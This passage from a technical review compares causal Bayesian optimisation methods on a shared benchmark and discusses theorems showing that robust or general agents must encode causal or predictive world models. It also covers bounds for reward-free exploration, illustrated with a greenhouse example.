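Durand and colleagues compared it with CEO and ordinary Bayesian optimisation only on Branchini and colleagues' three small tasks, where it had better outcomes on average over the 30 trials. They did not test a graph-first method either. The evidence in these three papers for joint learning over graph-first learning therefore comes from only one three-variable chain.

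### A common benchmark

Each of these papers used its own tasks and baselines. Huang and colleagues instead ran existing programs on a common set of 13 tasks, with budgets of 20, 50 and 100 trials and 20 random seeds. They compared ordinary Bayesian optimisation with seven causal methods on the eight tasks with hard interventions, and with two causal methods on the five tasks with soft interventions. CEO was the only method tested that has to learn the graph. They left out GACBO because they had no compatible public program for it, and they did not test Durand and colleagues' method either.

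The table gives GAP scores after 100 trials on six of the tasks with hard interventions.

| Task | Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | Known-graph method | CEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToyGraph (three-variable chain) | 0.346 | 0.810 | 0.654 |
| Synthetic (with latent confounders) | 0.401 | 0.658 | 0.565 |
| Synthetic-2 (another chain) | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.378 |
| Chain-hard (four variables) | 0.721 | 0.688 | 0.502 |
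| Ecology (coral reef) | 0.799 | 0.511 | 0.336 |
| Protein signalling | 0.751 | 0.449 | 0.275 |

CEO scored below the known-graph method on all six tasks. Having to learn the graph may explain part of the difference, but ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which also had no graph, beat CEO on the last three tasks. Branchini and colleagues reported the opposite ranking on the three-variable chain, with CEO scoring 0.75 and the known-graph method 0.66. The two studies used different programs and starting data, so it remains unclear which method is better on that chain.

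GAP scores also need careful reading. With T trials, the score is

GAP = [R + (T − t*)/T] / [1 + (T − 1)/T]

where R is the share of the possible improvement achieved by the end and t* is the trial that first reached the final best value. Suppose a run achieves 80 percent of the possible improvement at trial 10 and then stays there for the rest of its 100 trials. It scores 0.85. An otherwise identical run that finds the optimum at trial 90 scores only 0.55, although it is never worse and ends up better. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second score, PA-GAP, that averages progress over the whole run and gives more weight to early trials. It puts the second run slightly ahead.

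The causal methods did not consistently beat the baseline on the soft-intervention tasks either. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation did better on Rosenbrock, a standard test function, where it scored 0.825 after 100 trials and the two causal methods scored 0.507 and 0.623. It did worse on Dropwave, another test function, scoring 0.024 against their 0.558 and 0.690. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that a non-causal method beat a known-graph method on Rosenbrock. Their explanation is that each step in that function simply adds its output to the next, so modelling the steps separately brings little benefit.

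### Why one ranking would mislead

Huang and colleagues ranked the methods on each task and compared their average ranks with the Nemenyi test. No two methods differed significantly at any budget, but the test could have missed real differences. With eight methods and eight tasks, two average ranks must differ by about 3.7 places to be significant at the 5 percent level, which would happen only if one method consistently ranked far above the other.

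The main difficulty in comparing the methods is that they solve different problems, which more tasks would not fix. One of the seven causal methods has to keep other outcomes within safe limits. Another uses information about the context of each trial, and a third was designed for systems that change over time, although the benchmark's systems do not. The known-graph methods are given the graph, while CEO must use trials to learn it. A single ranking would penalise methods for solving harder problems and favour those with more information. Huang and colleagues therefore give the average ranks only as a description, and compare methods directly only when they solve the same problem.

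Their benchmark also assigns the same cost to every intervention, although several of the methods were designed to take costs into account. They used each program's default settings instead of tuning it to the task.

### What happens when the graph is wrong

Huang and colleagues also tested how six of the causal methods perform when one arrow in the graph they receive is added, removed or reversed, while the simulated system stays the same. For each type of error, they compared 288 average scores (six methods, eight tasks, three budgets, and both GAP and PA-GAP) with those from the main benchmark.

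| Error in the graph | Score fell | Score rose | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow added | 150 (52%) | 78 (27%) | 60 (21%) |
| Arrow removed | 153 (53%) | 76 (26%) | 59 (20%) |
| Arrow reversed | 156 (54%) | 75 (26%) | 57 (20%) |

Scores fell most consistently for the known-graph method of Aglietti and colleagues, in 34 to 37 of its 48 comparisons for each type of error. About a quarter of all scores rose. Huang and colleagues attribute these rises to the limited number of trials, in which a wrong graph can by chance weaken a misleading prior or send the search in a useful direction.

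However, these figures don't isolate the harm from the wrong arrows, because the scores with correct and incorrect graphs came from separate sets of runs. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation doesn't use the graph, so its scores should have stayed about the same, but its GAP score on the Ecology task with 100 trials fell from 0.799 to 0.160. With 20 trials, its score fell on five of the eight tasks. Something other than the graph changed between the two sets of runs, and it could also account for many of the changes in the other methods' scores. A fair test would compare the correct and incorrect graphs in the same set of runs.

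A companion test hides one variable from the learner to imitate a latent confounder. Huang and colleagues describe both tests as pilots and consider robustness to latent confounders an open problem.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared correct and incorrect graphs and found that the type of error matters. Extra arrows made a known-graph method learn more slowly, because it had to model the effects of more variables. Missing arrows led to poor results, because the method could no longer learn the true equations. On the viral-load task, GACBO, which started without a graph, did significantly better than a known-graph method whose graph lacked only two arrows.

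## When a fuller causal model is needed

The methods compared so far look for the best intervention on a system that stays the same. In that setting, an experimenter can often do well without learning the reward's parents, and facts that can't change the choice of intervention have no value of information. Such facts may matter later if part of the system changes or someone wants a different outcome.

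### A best arm that stops working

Suppose a grower can treat each bed of soil with compost, mineral fertiliser or nothing. Compost activates soil bacteria, which release nitrogen, while fertiliser adds nitrogen directly. With no treatment, the bacteria stay inactive. A crop succeeds 80 percent of the time if nitrogen is high and 30 percent if it is low.

| Treatment | Nitrogen high | Crop succeeds | Crop succeeds in sterilised soil |
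|---|---|---|---|
| Compost | 90% | 75% | 40% |
| Fertiliser | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| Nothing | 20% | 40% | 40% |

An optimiser who records only treatments and harvests will settle on compost without learning why it works. Then the supplier starts sterilising the soil, which keeps the bacteria inactive whatever the grower adds. This removes the arrow from compost to bacteria on the causal graph. A grower who knows the graph and hears about the change can work out the last column from old records, because compost affects nitrogen only through the bacteria and the untreated beds already show what happens when the bacteria are inactive. This grower switches to fertiliser without running any new trials.

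The optimiser has to learn of the change from failed crops. After 1,000 beds with compost and 100 with fertiliser, compost's running average takes about 400 more beds to fall below fertiliser's, and about 100 extra crops are lost. An optimiser who knows that something has changed can discard the old records and compare the two treatments again. A standard test at the 5 percent level, with a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference, needs about 79 beds per treatment, and about 20 extra crops are lost.

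The graph also helps if nobody announces the change. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats a change in conditions as an intervention on a causal model, and updates beliefs about what has changed while planning what to do. Suppose the grower thinks the probability of sterilisation is 10 percent, and fertiliser becomes the better choice above 29 percent. Two failed compost beds in a row raise the probability to 39 percent, and one low nitrogen reading after compost raises it to 47 percent.

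### Robust choices require causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask whether an agent could cope with many such changes without a causal model. Their agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing some variables, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine the utility, just as a doctor's diagnosis doesn't change the patient's disease. The best decision rule must also depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could use the same rule everywhere.

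The changes Richens and Everitt consider are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f ignores all other variables. For example, f could set v to a fixed value, add a constant to it or switch 0 and 1. They exclude more general soft interventions because some would create a cycle in the graph, so specifying which ones are allowed would already require knowing the graph. They include mixtures, which apply one of several local interventions at random with known probabilities.

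They prove that for almost all such tasks the optimal decision rules under every mixture determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, its choices determine an approximate model. The error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak arrows may be missing. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these changes.

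The agent learns what has changed but can't retrain under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't make random decisions there to see what happens. To decide well from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and their symptoms are related.

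### How choices reveal the model

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. In the earlier two-variable example, the records fit both X → Y and Y → X. Y is 1 in half of all cases and in 80 percent of cases with X = 1. Suppose an agent must guess Y without seeing either variable, and earns 1 for a correct guess.

The agent is now told that X will be set to 1 with probability q, and that otherwise Y will be set to 0. If X causes Y, Y equals 1 with probability 0.8q, so the agent should guess 1 once q exceeds 0.625. If Y causes X, setting X does not affect Y, so Y equals 1 with probability 0.5q and guessing 1 is never better than guessing 0. An observer who knows the utility can therefore learn the causal direction, which could not be determined from the records, by seeing whether and at what value of q the guess changes.

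A slightly suboptimal agent gives a less precise answer. If X causes Y and the agent may lose up to 0.05, its guess can change at any q between 0.594 and 0.656. The observer would estimate the probability of Y = 1 after setting X to 1 as between 0.76 and 0.84. For larger systems, the observer starts with the direct causes of the utility and works upstream, using the probabilities already found to isolate the next one.

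### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes an agent that makes good decisions under a very large set of changes, covering every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to need less causal knowledge, but they don't work out how much less. For example, the grower could prepare for sterilised soil without knowing how the greenhouse responds to frost.

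The theorem's "almost all" excludes finely balanced systems. For example, if X changes the variance of Y but not its mean, and the utility depends only on the mean, no decision will reveal the arrow from X to Y. The theorem also doesn't cover how an agent could acquire the model. If its training data can't distinguish X → Y from Y → X, the agent can't learn to handle every change, however long it trains.

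Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't cover the greenhouse, because the grower's decision affects the crop through bacteria and nitrogen. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to decisions that affect the environment. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent's choices are enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

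A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, whereas the theorem's agent is told about them directly. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that coping with unannounced changes is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must have learned the causal model too.

The post's other objection is that "world model" suggests a component the agent consults when it decides, while the theorem only concerns behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but the agent might not store or use anything like it. The objection doesn't weaken the conclusion that good choices under all these changes require the information in a causal model.

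### New goals require less than new conditions

An agent that pursues many goals in an unchanged environment needs a different kind of model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study environments with a finite number of states, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Their agent can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its choices determine each probability P to within

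√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of one half and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points when n = 101 and 2.4 points when n = 1,001. In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, such as "at most 70 of 100 attempts reach s′" and "more than 70 do". The threshold at which its preference changes can be used to estimate roughly how often an attempt succeeds. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from its choices.

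This model predicts what each action leads to, and it can leave out how variables within a state affect one another. Suppose the grower measures bacteria and nitrogen every week. A table of next week's measurements after each treatment is enough to plan for any goal that those treatments can achieve. The same table might fit both a greenhouse where bacteria raise nitrogen and one where nitrogen feeds bacteria. Killing the bacteria would stop compost from working only in the first greenhouse. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

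*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that randomise and only do well on average. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, the predictive model contains causal knowledge about the effects of actions. It doesn't generally reveal causal relations between variables measured at the same time, or what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Nayebi and Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theory to environments the agent can't fully observe.

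Nayebi stresses that agents need only the structure their tasks test. A single task may test very little. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for one reward contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full predictive model of the same environment has 2,000 probabilities.

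### Exploring before the objective is known

An experimenter who expects several objectives can explore once and reuse the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot arm that must learn dozens of tasks, a regulator who applies several safety criteria to data from a deployed system, and a drug trial that researchers later reanalyse for other outcomes. In the greenhouse, high nitrogen might turn out to pollute a stream. If each bed with high nitrogen did damage worth more than half a crop, the best choice would be to apply no treatment. The grower could work this out immediately only if they had recorded nitrogen as well as harvests.

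Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study the extreme case, in which the learner explores without any reward and must then find a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward someone specifies. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, pretend that reaching that state at that time is the only goal, and use an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that reach it.
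2. Follow a random mixture of these policies to collect data.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the data.
4. When a real reward arrives, plan with the estimated probabilities.

Some states are almost impossible to reach under any policy. The algorithm can ignore them because they hardly affect the total reward.

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the acceptable loss in total reward. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that preparing for every possible reward takes at least on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes when the transition probabilities can differ between steps. Earlier algorithms achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. For one known reward, the corresponding rate is SAH³/ε², smaller by a factor of S.

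The extra factor arises because a learner preparing for any reward must know how likely each of the S possible next states is, since a later reward could make any of them important. With only one reward, the learner needs just the average future reward after each action.

### How many objectives repay the exploration

Relearning from scratch for each of N objectives takes about N times as many episodes as learning one. Preparing for every objective takes about S times as many. If constants and logarithms are similar, full exploration therefore pays for itself once N exceeds S. With 20 states, five actions, ten steps and ε = 0.2, the formulas give 2.5 million episodes for one objective and 50 million for all of them:

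| Number of objectives | Relearning each time | Exploring once for any objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 million | 50 million |
| 5 | 12.5 million | 50 million |
| 20 | 50 million | 50 million |
| 100 | 250 million | 50 million |

The totals leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing the plans but not for predicting how long either would take.

Preparing for a limited set of objectives can take much less exploration. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) gives an algorithm that explores without rewards and then finds good policies for N tasks. The number of episodes is proportional to the sum of log N and a second logarithm that depends on the size of the problem. If the second logarithm is 30, preparing for 100 tasks takes only about 15 percent more episodes than preparing for one. Using a similar algorithm separately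 for each task would take 100 times as many episodes as preparing for one.

The tasks must not depend on the exploration data. An engineer who looks at a robot's behaviour, adjusts the reward and tries again could end up with a reward for which the data happen to be misleading. Jin and colleagues give this trial and error as a reason to prepare for every reward.

The best guarantees for a limited set of rewards also require high accuracy. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that preparing for a moderate number of fixed rewards can take about as many episodes as learning one, but its bound includes a second term of order H⁶A⁴S⁴/ε. Ridel and Cohen reduce that term to H⁴S²A/ε. In the example above, the reduced term is still 100 million episodes, which is 40 times the main term and twice the figure for preparing for every reward. It becomes small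 relative to the main term only when ε is well below 0.005. At ordinary accuracy, the break-even point of about 20 objectives is therefore the better guide to what these bounds guarantee.

### When relearning is cheaper

In the greenhouse, relearning after a known change takes about 20 crops. If learning the full graph takes 60 crops, the graph saves that many after three changes. If it helps with only half the changes, because the others involve variables the grower never measured, it takes six changes. Relearning takes more crops when there are more treatments to compare, so the case for a causal model is stronger with hundreds of treatments than with two.

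An experimenter who can't predict the number of objectives can delay the decision to explore fully. With 20 states, they can relearn for each of the first 20 objectives and explore fully only if there is a 21st. Under the simple estimates in the table, this takes at most twice as many episodes as the best plan chosen in hindsight. Data from earlier objectives may reduce the number of episodes further, although Zhang, Ma and Singla warn that exploration for one task can neglect states that matter for another.

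Counting episodes also leaves out the reward lost while exploring. Zhang, Ma and Singla report that a learner that ignores rewards can find a good policy about as quickly as one that pursues them, and suggest that exploitation is probably needed only to limit this lost reward, or regret. Ignoring rewards for millions of episodes does little harm for a simulated robot, but in a clinic each episode might be a patient who receives a worse treatment.

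Transition data can also become outdated. Reward-free exploration assumes that only the objective changes. If the soil were sterilised, the grower's predictions for compost would be wrong whatever the objective. A causal graph would show which estimates were still usable. Sterilising the soil doesn't change how nitrogen affects harvests, so the grower would need to replace only the part of the model that describes how compost affects bacteria.

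A model without a causal graph may be good enough even under new conditions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared prediction models with and without a graph on matched data. When all variables were observable, the model without a graph had the same error under changed conditions as the one with a graph. The correct graph helped when some variables were hidden, and an incorrect graph made transfer much worse. Transfer also depended on the mechanisms staying the same and the change not being too large.

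Relearning is possible only if the experimenter can recover from failures under the new conditions, as the grower can after losing 20 crops. The doctor on the new ward can't treat patients at random to see what works, so any causal knowledge the doctor's first decisions there require has to come from earlier experience.
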